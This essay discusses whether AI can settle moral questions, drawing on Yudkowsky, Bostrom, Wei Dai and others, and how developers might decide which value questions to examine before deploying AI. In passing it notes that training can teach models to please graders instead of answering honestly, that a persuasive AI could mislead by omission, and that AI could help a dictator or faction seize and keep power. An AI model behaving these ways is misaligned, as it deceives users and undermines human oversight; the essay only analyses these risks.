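The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he said without giving him what he wanted. Yudkowsky calls the choice that Fred would make if he knew the truth his volition, and he wanted an AI to work out the volition of humanity in roughly these steps:

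1. Find what each person would want if they knew more. Fred would ask for box B.
2. Find what they would want if they could think faster and better. A man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might see a simpler way after another week.
3. Allow for the kind of person each of them wishes to be. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI leaves the murder out.
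4. Model how people would change by living and arguing together, since nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.
5. Look for wishes that agree. Strong and settled wishes count for more than weak or confused ones, so a firm 10% of humanity might outweigh a muddled 60%.
6. Act on the result, which could mean replacing the whole procedure with one that people would like better.

Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be cautious. If people's future wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, it should stop and call a programmer instead of guessing. It should also need much more agreement to do something than to prevent something. For example, if our distant descendants would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive could follow, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a fairly good reason to stop them from destroying all of it. Before publishing the essay,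 Yudkowsky began to doubt that the rules about agreement belonged in the starting version, because they might make a bad start too hard to correct. He has since said that the whole scheme is too difficult to be the goal of the first very powerful AI.

His reason for wanting such a scheme is still good. Programmers who wrote their own moral principles into a powerful AI might make their mistakes permanent. He points out that in 1800 even most American abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

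The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general approach "indirect normativity" in *Superintelligence* (2014). It means giving an AI a procedure for working out what is right instead of telling it what is right. Bostrom argued that people may be mistaken about what they want and what is good for them. He thought a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would probably have truer beliefs than ours on most subjects, so people should defer to its opinion where they can.

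Bostrom also considered telling the AI to do whatever is morally right. This avoids relying on human wishes, but the right action might turn out to be terrible for us. If the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure, for example, the AI might replace humanity with creatures that feel more of it. A gentler instruction would be to choose the morally permissible action that best fits humanity's extrapolated volition.

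### Postponing philosophy

Bostrom argued that a philosopher who solves an old problem today gives the world the answer sooner. If much abler minds will exist within a few decades, having the answer early may be worth little, and philosophers could do more good by helping to make their arrival safe. He made an exception for questions that people have to answer in the meantime.

Some people who work on AI safety plan along these lines. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, describes one such person, who expects a well-aligned AI to quickly copy human minds into computers. Those copies could then take their time settling the philosophical questions.

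Bostrom's argument has held up well for mathematics, since AI now proves theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. But many moral decisions, unlike most proofs, can't wait. The daughter with the frail father has to decide before winter. Farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, and if this is wrong, each year of delay adds to the wrong.

Bostrom could put such cases under his exception, but that would make the exception very large. It also has to cover the philosophical questions that the procedure itself depends on, such as what counts as a wish and whose wishes matter. Developers also can't keep today's AI away from philosophy until its successors are ready. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), argues that AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them. An AI negotiator, for instance, has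 to judge whether a tactic counts as manipulation even if people learned the word before anyone had thought of the tactic.

Postponing value questions also works only if people can still change course once they find better answers. The philosopher William MacAskill, in an interview with Rob Wiblin, opposes permanently locking in today's best guesses, because they probably contain errors that nobody can see yet. Wei Dai worries that once technology makes such lock-in possible, many people will choose it to prove their loyalty to a religion or an ideology. So someone who wants to leave philosophy to later minds has to work now to keep the question open.

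### Three choices that come before the answer

Yudkowsky admitted that the decision "to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". Before an AI can extrapolate people's values, its developers have to choose whose values it starts from, how it idealises them and when it stops.

Yudkowsky would start with the people now alive and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees in the next round. This is a bit like an all-male electorate deciding whether women should vote, which men eventually agreed to after women had waited a long time. Infants raise a stranger problem. If an AI extrapolated each person separately, it might turn a six-month-old into an extremely clever infant, because a baby doesn't want to become an adult. Its parents want that for it. Partly for this reason, Yudkowsky preferred to extrapolate everyone together, and he accepted that extrapolating people separately would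 make a moral choice in advance.

How the AI idealises people can matter even more. Suppose a village of 100 people must decide whether to ban factory farming. Thirty favour a ban and thirty would oppose it whatever they learned. The other forty are soft-hearted people who buy cheap pork without thinking about it and wish they weren't so easily upset.

One AI first models what the forty would want if they knew more, by simulating each of them spending a week in a pig shed. They come out thinking of pigs much as they think of dogs, and no longer wish to be tougher. The village then favors the ban by 70 to 30. A second AI first models the forty as more like the people they wished they were, which makes them calmer, and then simulates the same week in the shed. They learn the same facts but are not much moved, and the village opposes the ban by 70 to 30.

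Both AIs followed Yudkowsky's steps, but in different orders. Distress may have helped the forty understand what a pig goes through, or it may have stopped them thinking clearly. The developers have to decide which before they can choose the order, and that is close to the question they wanted the AI to answer. Yudkowsky's formula allows for this by having the AI extrapolate people in the way they would wish, but the forty would ask for the second order before their week in the shed and the first after it.

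Yudkowsky accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, and he did not mind as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. That is reasonable if every endpoint is good, but here the endpoints differ a great deal for the pigs.

The AI also has to decide when to end the imaginary people's reflection. The longer they reflect, the less the living people they are based on will recognise the result. Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would approve or reject the predicted outcome before the AI acted. A judge from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might well have rejected it. But without a judge, nobody would catch a real disaster, and a disaster might look as strange as an improvement.

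### Checking a proof and checking a moral answer

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof together with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step against the rules of logic. Mathematicians therefore only had to check that the Lean statement meant the same thing as the conjecture, and could accept the proof without trusting the models.

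The proof assistant Lean can check the logic of moral arguments as well as mathematical proofs. Take the argument that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small benefit, that factory farming does this, and that factory farming is therefore wrong. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows. But a pork producer would reject one of the first two claims, and Lean can't determine whether those are true. Mathematicians also begin from unproved assumptions, but nearly all of them accept the same ones, while people arguing about ethics often disagree about their starting assumptions.

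Wei Dai (2019), in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, thinks the difference may go deeper. A proof ends a mathematical debate, perhaps after a round or two of finding and fixing mistakes. A philosophical debate may have no limit on the number of rounds, because someone can always raise a new argument. He compares philosophy to a theoretical computer that can revise what it has already printed. Such a machine solves a problem if it eventually settles on the right answer, but an observer can't tell whether its current answer is final.

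If philosophy works this way, imitating philosophers is a risky way to build an AI philosopher. The AI might give the same answers as people for years and then settle on different conclusions, and nobody could detect this because nobody knows what people would have concluded. Wei Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, judging them, and being changed by them, which affects what one proposes and how one judges next. Developers might train an AI to judge ideas fairly well, but they have far fewer examples of good new ideas to train on and no record of what changes inside a philosopher's head.

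His underlying concern is that nobody understands what makes philosophical reasoning good, at least not as well as people understand what makes a proof good. Wei Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares philosophy with image generation. Image generators used to draw hands with six fingers. Developers could easily get more photographs of hands and check the results by counting fingers, and within a couple of years the hands were much better. For philosophy, they have little good material, no quick way to produce more, and no easy way to see whether the AI is improving.

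### Whether AI could do philosophy anyway

One reader replied to Wei Dai that people would notice if an AI was bad at philosophy and would not give it power, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that couldn't do mathematics. This is probably right about gross incompetence, but people may miss a subtle mistake in good prose. Readers already rate AI moral advice highly, and their ratings are weak evidence of whether it is correct.

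Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, he puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. He argues that humans already know many things they can't verify, such as that the universe is more than five minutes old, even though evolution never selected them for philosophical skill. Developers who aimed for that skill directly might do better.

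One of Adelstein's plans relies on judging philosophy being easier than writing it. A student, for example, can see that Derek Parfit argues better than she does. Philosophers could therefore grade AI models on how well they reason, the best models could grade the next generation, and so on. But each generation could also pass its mistakes to the next. If each passed on 95% of what makes reasoning good, only about 36% would be left after twenty generations. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for the research group Forethought, doubted that this kind of self-evaluation works well enough. Adelstein grants that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree.

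Adelstein prefers a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several AIs with different habits of reasoning. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, while another looked for simple theories. They would test all of them on questions with known answers, in subjects such as physics and forecasting, then put the moral questions to whichever did best. An AI at least couldn't pass these tests just by arguing persuasively. But a preference for simple theories could help an AI in physics and mislead it in ethics, if people have several values that no formula combines. Adelstein concedes that good reasoning may not be enough without the right intuitions to start from.

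How far AI's success in other fields would carry over to philosophy depends partly on how unusual philosophy is. The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks it is a science, though not a natural science, and much less special than most philosophers believe. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) considers what this would mean for AI. If he is right, an AI that gets better at science should get better at philosophy too. That seems more likely for questions about logic and probability than for questions about how much a man's independence is worth.

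Adelstein would also trust the answers on which very different AIs agree. Their agreement would be good evidence if they had reached it independently, but it is weaker evidence if they learned from much the same text.

AI can help with moral questions by supplying arguments that people then assess for themselves. Clay and Ontiveros think that AI tools could affect philosophy as much as writing did. Some academic philosophers already use them in their research, and Dan Kaufman's complaint about this appears in Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026). An AI might point out to the daughter that she would be furious if anyone overruled her own choices to keep her safe, and she can then judge whether the comparison is fair. A persuasive AI could still mislead her by leaving out the best argument on the other side, so she would do well to ask someone else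 for it.

People have made moral progress without a way to verify their answers. In the 1780s nobody could prove to a British merchant that the slave trade was wrong. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, described what it was like, and campaigners asked why a man's liberty should depend on his colour. People changed their minds, and hardly anyone now thinks they were mistaken. It would therefore be unfair to demand verification of AI alone. But the people who changed their minds could follow the reasons, and their opponents had decades to answer. A society that accepted an AI's verdict on trust would do so without understanding the reasons or giving opponents time to challenge them.

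### Accepting a moral conclusion on trust

Moral deference means accepting a moral conclusion because of who or what reached it, without seeing the reasons oneself. Most people find this odder than deferring about facts. For example, a man who stops eating fish because a friend says it is wrong, but can't explain why it is wrong, seems stranger than one who stops because a marine biologist says that fish contains mercury.

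The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that someone who accepts a moral judgment purely on trust lacks moral understanding, the ability to see why something is right or wrong and to apply the reasons to new cases. For example, someone who has only been told that eating meat is wrong won't know whether it is wrong to eat oysters. In her view, such a person also deserves less credit for doing the right thing, because they aren't responding to what makes it right.

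David Enoch replied in 2014 that other people's interests matter more than one's own moral achievement. He argued that someone who might otherwise wrong another person should follow a friend they know to be a more reliable judge of moral questions, and that refusing would be self-indulgent. Enoch seems right when a mistake would harm others, and people often defer in this way when they know they are too angry or tired to judge fairly.

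But his argument depends on knowing who is more reliable, and Sarah McGrath has pointed out that this is hard to establish in ethics. A person can check a friend's moral judgement only against her own. If she has known the friend for thirty years, she has at least seen how he treats people when treating them well requires a sacrifice. She can't know an AI model in this way, and the company may soon replace it.

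Deferring to AI can have drawbacks even when its answer is right. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, compares a cancer diagnosis with a prison sentence. A patient mostly wants a correct diagnosis, whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. A defendant sentenced by a robot loses something even if the sentence is fair, because a human judge is a fellow citizen who has to answer for her decision. That loss may still be worth accepting. For example, a Black defendant might gladly choose the robot over a racist judge.

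Tasioulas also thinks that some choices have several acceptable answers and no best one. For a particular woman, teaching may be a better career than surgery but no better than a few others, and she shapes her own life by choosing between teaching and those others. If the father's choice between his home and a care home is like that, there is no best answer for an AI to find, which strengthens the case for letting him decide.

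### What kind of answer an AI could give

Whether an AI can discover moral answers depends on what kind of thing a moral answer is, which is a question in metaethics. Three views on that question lead to quite different conclusions about AI.

Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. An AI's answer to a moral question could be more useful on this view than on any other, because it could correct a mistake that all of humanity shares. It would also be the hardest to check, because if we could all be wrong, neither our agreement nor our disagreement with the AI would prove much.

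According to constructivists, a moral claim is true if people would accept it after reasoning in the right way. An AI's answer is then a kind of forecast, and people can test some forecasts. Researchers could ask an AI to predict how 200 residents will judge a plan for a refugee hostel after a month of discussion, then hold the discussion and compare the results. Adelstein notes that moral truths of this kind would be easier for AI to find. But nobody can test a forecast of what people would accept after a thousand years of reflection. Someone also has to decide which way of reasoning is right, because the two AIs in the pig-farming village could both have forecast perfectly even if their answers differed.

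Expressivists think that someone who calls factory farming wrong is mainly expressing disapproval of it, not reporting a fact. Many of them still think that attitudes can be better or worse, for example because some rest on false beliefs or conflict with each other. An AI could point out such faults, but a person who simply adopted its attitudes would be following its lead more than believing its report of a fact.

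Today's AI also may not have attitudes to follow. Lu (*Meta-ethics and AI*, 2026) says that an AI would have an ethics of its own only if it could derive moral principles, intend to act on them and revise them on reflection. Lu thinks current language models do none of this, partly because they just predict the next piece of text. That reason is weak, since models built on the same kind of prediction have proved famous conjectures. But if Lu's conclusion is right, anyone who defers to a chatbot's disapproval is really deferring to the company that adjusted it and the people who wrote its training text.

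These views also affect the case for postponing philosophy, which is strongest if there are answers for more capable minds to find. One of Wei Dai's critics suggested that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, any more than there are correct preferences. In that case, more capable minds couldn't discover how people should reason, because the answer would depend on a choice people haven't made. Another reader pointed out that this would make it more urgent for people to decide how they want to reason before they hand the job over.

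Philosophers have long argued about these views and show no sign of agreeing, so it would be unwise to rely on an AI in a way that makes sense only if a particular one is true.

### When deference would be reasonable

Deferring to an AI on a question of value would be reasonable if several conditions held together. Today's systems meet them unevenly.

| Condition | Is it met at the end of 2026? |
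|---|---|
| The question has an answer that the AI is better placed to find | Often for facts, law and contradictions in a person's views; unknown for how to weigh one value against another |
| Someone has independent evidence that the AI is reliable on this kind of question | In mathematics and parts of science; not on disputed moral questions |
| The AI gives its honest best answer, even if a user or a grader would prefer another | Not dependably, since training can teach models to please whoever scores them |
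| The people bound by the answer accept the procedure as fair | Sometimes in a family or a club; not for humanity as a whole |
| People can reverse the decision if it turns out badly | For most private advice; not for a plan that is meant to be permanent |
| Nobody loses something important by not deciding for themselves | Depends on the question, as with the diagnosis and the prison sentence |

After a quick check, the daughter can reasonably take an AI's word on how often men of her father's age break a hip, or whether the law lets her overrule him. She should not take its word that his safety matters more than his independence. That question fails the second condition, fails the fourth unless her father has agreed to let a machine settle it, and probably fails the last. Asking an AI to write permanent moral principles for the world, as a government might, would fail nearly all of the conditions.

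People might still give an AI's moral objections more weight than its moral instructions, as Yudkowsky suggested when he wanted his system to listen carefully for "no". If an AI warns a council that its hostel plan would split up families, the council can spend a week checking, and loses little if the warning was mistaken. But this works only when waiting does little harm. If it is January and people are sleeping in the park, a week's delay harms them, and the councillors have to decide for themselves whether the warning justifies it.

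## Deciding what must be examined before deployment

Pre-deployment examination is the study, before release, of the value questions that an AI system raises. Nobody can study all of these questions, and each month of study delays the system's benefits, so developers and officials have to decide which questions can't wait until after release and how long to spend on them.

### Reasons to start early

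The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that people's duties grow with the reach of their power. A medieval farmer could harm his village but not the climate, so he could act well without knowing much about the distant future. Modern technology affects people on other continents and people not yet born, so Jonas concluded that anyone who uses it has a duty to find out what it will do. Because the power to act grows faster than the ability to predict, they also have a duty to admit how much they don't know.

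Jonas wanted people to give bad forecasts more weight when forecasts conflict. He argued that evolution can survive its mistakes because it makes many small changes, while technology makes a few enormous ones. He thought a person may gamble with her own property, and sometimes with other people's, but nobody may stake the existence of humanity on the hope of a better life. He allowed such a gamble only to avert a disaster of the same size.

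Jonas's rule is hard to apply when the forecasts on both sides are frightening. Germany closed its nuclear power stations partly because people feared an accident, and for years it burned more coal in their place. Economists later estimated that this cost billions of euros a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution. Jonas's argument is more useful for showing that someone has to look ahead than for deciding which danger they should fear most.

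The philosopher James Moor gave a more practical reason to start early. New technology lets people do things that existing rules cover badly or not at all. Moor named these gaps "policy vacuums" in 1985, as Prior and Rogerson recount in *Ethics and Emerging Technologies*. For example, a widow might pay for a chatbot that talks like her late husband, based on thousands of his messages. Most families have no rule about whether his children can object. Such a rule is also hard to write, because people don't agree on what the chatbot is. It isn't quite like a photograph, which the widow can own, or like her husband, whom she can't.

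In *Why We Need Better Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, first published in 2005, Moor (2009) added that ethical problems multiply as a technology spreads and its effects on society grow. He thought of ethics as continuing work that philosophers should do with engineers and social scientists while a technology develops. This supports starting early, but he did not want philosophers to settle every question before launch.

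In *Towards Innovation Democracy?*, Stirling (2014) lists asbestos, leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) among the innovations whose harm people recognised too late. The delay damaged health and the environment, and hurt the firms and countries that had committed to the wrong product. Stirling blames a habit of asking only whether a technology's direct risks are tolerable, often when it is too late to change much. He would ask earlier which direction innovation should take, what the alternatives are and who decides.

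### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). By the time people know what a technology does, other things have come to depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

AI companies already find it hard to change products that people depend on. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, an older model that many people had grown attached to. Users protested so strongly that the company brought it back for paying customers within days, and it took another six months to retire the model from ChatGPT. OpenAI was changing only one product, which it fully controlled, so a government that wanted to change how millions of people use AI companions would find it much harder.

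One argument against examining a technology early is that little is known about its effects at the start. Collingridge recalled a British Royal Commission from the first years of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. This was a reasonable concern, because dust was a nuisance and the commissioners could do something about it. They could hardly have predicted suburbs, traffic jams and a changing climate with enough confidence to restrict cars.

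A careful examination can miss the main harm, as happened with CFCs. Chemists developed them for refrigerators in 1928 because the gases then in use were poisonous or flammable. Tests correctly showed that CFCs were neither, but until 1974 nobody realised that they could destroy the ozone layer. In contrast, a British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban all kinds of asbestos until 1999. Earlier examination might have done little to prevent the harm from CFCs, while for asbestos people mainly needed to act on what they had found.

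David Sanford Horner doubts that anyone can fill Moor's policy vacuums by anticipating them. Forecasters work with poor information, technologies develop in sudden jumps, and remedies backfire. Predictions can also change what they predict. If a newspaper warned that AI companions would empty the local social club, members might attend more often to prevent this, or they might stop going immediately.

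The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* argues that merely reacting to technology has failed, and that people can identify some ethical issues in advance and use them to shape what engineers build. But it leaves open, at the start, whether truly transformative AI is too far beyond today's systems for this to work.

This seems about right for the systems discussed so far. Before launching a companion chatbot, a developer can know that some users will be lonely, some will be children, and the company will earn more if they stay online, even though nobody can predict everything the chatbot will do to friendship.

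Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A council that rents an AI mediator by the month and keeps its human mediators can easily reverse its decision. A council that dismisses them and signs a ten-year contract might get a better price, but it needs to be much surer about the future.

### Lock-in

Collingridge's advice works only if people can still correct their mistakes, which lock-in prevents. Ordinary technologies cause some lock-in, as when a city builds its suburbs around the car. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) argues that advanced AI could cause much more.

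They think that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. Governments would then face many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, with institutions designed for a slower world. AI could also remove things that have made past regimes temporary. A dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can desert him. If AI systems did those jobs, he could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal one and replace the others with new copies of it whenever he liked. Two countries could also use AI to enforce a treaty that neither could leave, even if both came to regret it.

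MacAskill and Moorhouse accept, for some problems, the common argument that people can leave them for AI to solve later if it turns out to be safe and extremely capable. For example, there may be little point in searching for drugs by hand today if AI will soon do it far better. But a problem can't be left for later if it will arrive before the AI that could solve it, or if the chance to act will disappear in the meantime. For example, people who had used an earlier AI to seize power would probably not use a later one to help them give it up.

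Some agreements are possible only before people learn who is going to win. Two rival countries might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them. They could agree in advance that the winner will share, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign. Moorhouse, in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, uses such deals to question the widely held view that people should put off long-lasting agreements until they know much more. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.

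Fear of lock-in can be a reason to make some commitments early. An agreement that no one may seize total power is a good candidate because it keeps other choices open, unlike an agreement on the one true religion.

The argument depends on forecasts that Collingridge would have distrusted. Regimes that expected to last forever have usually collapsed, though none of them had an AI army. But a modest chance of permanent error can justify a lot of preparation, and some of that preparation would be useful even if AI progress stopped now. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to decide in advance what an AI should do if it has been told to obey both a constitution and a president, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional.

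Others want to slow down AI development as a whole. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. The group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence, but it wants the world to be ready for it.

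### Treating a new technology as an experiment

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, starts from the fact that surprises will happen however carefully people try to predict them. He calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of using it. A new bridge of a familiar design isn't experimental, but Google Glass, glasses with a camera and a small display, was. A technology can also be experimental in only some respects. For example, engineers have run nuclear reactors for decades but have hardly begun to learn about storing the waste for 10,000 years.

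On this view, releasing an experimental technology is already an experiment on society. Van de Poel wants people to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and be able and willing to stop. His other conditions include containing the risks, avoiding lock-in, protecting vulnerable people and getting approval from a democratically legitimate body.

He also warns that trying to foresee everything can distract people. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny robots that copy themselves until they have consumed the planet. This "grey goo" scenario became famous, but Drexler himself later thought it unlikely and less important than other worries about nanotechnology.

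Medical researchers ask each volunteer for informed consent, and two engineering ethicists, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, proposed the same rule for new technologies. Van de Poel finds it unworkable. If a chemical plant might explode, everyone nearby shares the risk, so requiring each person's consent would let any one of them veto the plant. People also can't consent to risks that nobody has discovered. He therefore starts from the broader principles behind medical consent, which are to avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly.

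According to *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments* (Oxford University Press), no institution has formally tested the idea of treating new technologies as continuing social experiments. The idea is plausible, because medicine does something similar when it tests a drug on a few volunteers, moves to larger trials, and keeps monitoring the drug after approval. But a drug trial involves a limited group of people, and researchers can stop giving them the drug, whereas a company can't recall an AI model it has released for anyone to download.

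An experiment also needs some examination before it starts. Otherwise, its sponsors may choose their measure of success after seeing the results, as the Dutch government did with its Covid app.

### What delay costs

Examination before deployment is harder to defend because delay does harm. Bostrom, who earlier recommended leaving some philosophy to more capable minds, now argues that people badly underestimate the harm of waiting for superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in an operation but will die soon without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them, including ageing.

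His simplest model assumes that people now have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, then launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

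Bostrom then asks how long to wait while researchers make the launch safer. A rough calculation shows the main trade-off. People with 40 years left have about a 2.5% chance of dying in the next year. If a year's work cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18%, the chance of surviving the launch would rise from 80% to 82%. That is a relative improvement of 2.5%, which would just offset the year's deaths. If the risk started at 5% and fell to 4.5%, the loss from waiting would be nearly five times the gain.

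In most of Bostrom's cases, the best delay is under ten years, and often no delay is best. Under many of his assumptions, he recommends reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. But he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The AI Futures Project's date would look harmful by this reckoning. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, waiting until that date would delay it by ten years. About 620 million people would die in that time, though nobody knows how many of them superintelligence could have saved.

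The result depends heavily on whose lives count. This model includes only people alive now. In 2003 Bostrom considered everyone who might ever live, and estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The difference between that figure and a few years comes mainly from a value choice. Bostrom acknowledges this, and when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he warned that other important factors would also affect the best date.

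Critics object to what the calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts. One reader pointed out in discussion that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that concern for one's children favours waiting longer, but added that concern for one's parents favours a shorter wait. Another reader noted that, under the simple model, killing 97% of people with certainty would be justified if the other 3% could live long enough, which hardly anyone would accept.

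The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speeding up "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, he mentions that he is 58, so he is among those who would lose most from a long delay if Bostrom is right.

The comparison with surgery is also weak because a heart patient chooses his own operation, whereas a few companies or governments would decide for everybody whether to deploy advanced AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. If so, the people in charge of a launch may be willing to take risks that the public would be right to refuse.

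Still, Bostrom is right that delay can kill people, and Jonas's rule makes this too easy to forget. But Bostrom's argument doesn't apply to every AI product. Delaying a companion chatbot deprives people of whatever comfort it would have given in the meantime, which is a much smaller loss than delaying a cure for ageing would cause.

### Known principles and missing institutions

Pope Leo XIV questioned the need for new principles when he spoke to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. He told them that "we already know many of the ethical principles" but lack institutions to put them into practice, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. The Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* quotes him calling the creation of those institutions the "most urgent"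 task. He wants independent oversight, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and get a remedy if it harms them.

Nobody needed a new moral theory to know that factories shouldn't poison their workers with asbestos, but for decades no institution made them stop. Similarly, we already know that a company shouldn't hide what it knows about how its chatbot affects children. An institution has to make it stop, and more study of the ethics would only give the company an excuse to wait.

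But principles that sound settled can still hide a dispute, as when both sides of the argument over risk scores wanted fairness. One of the Pope's points was that machines are tools, not persons. Most people probably agree about today's systems, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think society may soon build machines whose moral status is unclear. An institution that treated this question as settled could efficiently enforce a mistake. But an institution can also settle disputes that principles leave open, which is a good reason to set it up before the system it will oversee.

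### A worked decision

A simple calculation can show how long it is worth delaying deployment to examine a plan. Suppose a city plans to offer an AI companion to older people who live alone. In this invented example, the companion's benefits are worth £100 million a year, but there is a 5% chance that friends and relatives will permanently lose the habit of visiting, at a cost of £5 billion. Examining the plan first would reduce that chance to 3%. This would lower the expected loss by £100 million, which equals one year of benefits, so the examination would justify a delay of up to a year.

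The gain from the examination is the reduction in the chance of error multiplied by the cost of the error, (0.05 − 0.03) × 5,000 = 100. Dividing this by the yearly benefit gives the longest delay the examination can justify, which is one year. If the city could restore the visits for 500, perhaps by paying for transport and lunches, the gain would be only 10, which would justify a delay of a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

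| Case | Fall in the chance of error | Cost of the error | Gain | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent error | 5% to 3% | 5,000 | 100 | 1 year |
| Error the city can undo | 5% to 3% | 500 | 10 | 5 weeks |
| Permanent error, weak examination | 5% to 4.8% | 5,000 | 10 | 5 weeks |
| Permanent error, benefits of 1,000 a year | 5% to 3% | 5,000 | 100 | 5 weeks |

With the longest delay, the city only breaks even before paying the examiners, so a shorter study that found most of the same problems would be better.

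A company could easily spend a year on a weak examination that changes almost nothing, and the city would struggle to tell it from a good one. Researchers would need about 1,500 examined systems and 1,500 unexamined ones to reliably distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 3% rate by counting failures. In practice these percentages are somebody's judgement, so the city should check whether a different guess would change its decision.

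The city could instead run the kind of experiment that van de Poel recommends, offering the companion to a tenth of the residents for a year. This would sacrifice 90 of the benefits instead of 100. If the companion caused the error, the damage to this group would be 500, a tenth of the damage from a full launch. Suppose the trial had a four-in-five chance of revealing the error soon enough to fix it for everyone else. The risk to the others would then fall from 5% to 1%, and the total expected damage would be 5% × 500 + 1% × 4,500, or 70. Launching immediately for everyone has an expected damage of 250, so the trial would prevent 180 of expected damage while giving up 90 of the benefits.

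That is much better than a year of study that only breaks even. But it depends on the error appearing within a year and the damage staying within the group. If the city's supplier had to publish the model for the trial, and copies could do the full damage elsewhere, the expected damage would still be 250, and the city would have given up 90 without reducing it.

### When people dispute what counts as an error

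The calculation is based on the assumption that fewer visits would be a mistake, and some residents might disagree. A man of 80 may prefer his AI companion to a neighbour who visits out of duty, and he could reasonably say that his free choice is not a mistake. If half the city puts the loss at 5,000 and the other half at zero, the first half should accept a delay of up to a year and the second half should accept none. An analyst could average the two and recommend six months, but the first half would find this too short and the second half would find it a waste of time.

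More research on visits wouldn't remove this disagreement, because both sides could accept that visits will fall by a third and still disagree about whether the city has lost anything. Examiners also can't reduce the chance of an error until somebody has defined what counts as one. They might make the companion remind people to ring their families, but the city would be evenly split over whether this was a safeguard or nagging.

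The sum also doesn't show who gets the benefits and who bears the losses. The company may receive most of the 100, while the loss falls on a sister who never used the companion and misses her brother. She might object even if the sum were positive.

Waiting to see how people feel could also give the wrong answer, because residents who had lived with companions for ten years might no longer miss the visits. Without a record of what they wanted before the launch, nobody could tell whether they had learned to prefer something better or just got used to less.

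### Which questions come first

These arguments suggest a rule for sorting value questions. A question should come before deployment if the wrong answer could cause serious harm of at least one of these kinds:

1. The harm is irreversible, or would cost so much to undo that nobody is likely to do it.
2. It falls on people who cannot consent, such as young children, people with advanced dementia or people who are not yet born.
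3. It changes how people judge the system, so that their later approval is poor evidence that the choice was right.

Other questions can wait until the technology is in use, as long as someone is watching for problems and has the power to fix them. The word "serious" matters because almost every product affects someone who didn't agree to it and changes tastes a little, so without that word the rule would delay even minor products such as a new font.

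| Question | When to examine it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should the company publish the model for anyone to copy? | Before | Nobody can recall the copies |
| May a tutor for six-year-olds present itself as a friend? | Before | The children can't consent, and may grow up expecting friends to behave like it |
| Should a companion encourage its users to see other people? | Before | Users may stop wanting to |
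| How formal should a companion sound? | During use | Users notice at once and can change the setting |
| How long should a mediator's statements be? | During use | Organisers can shorten the next one |

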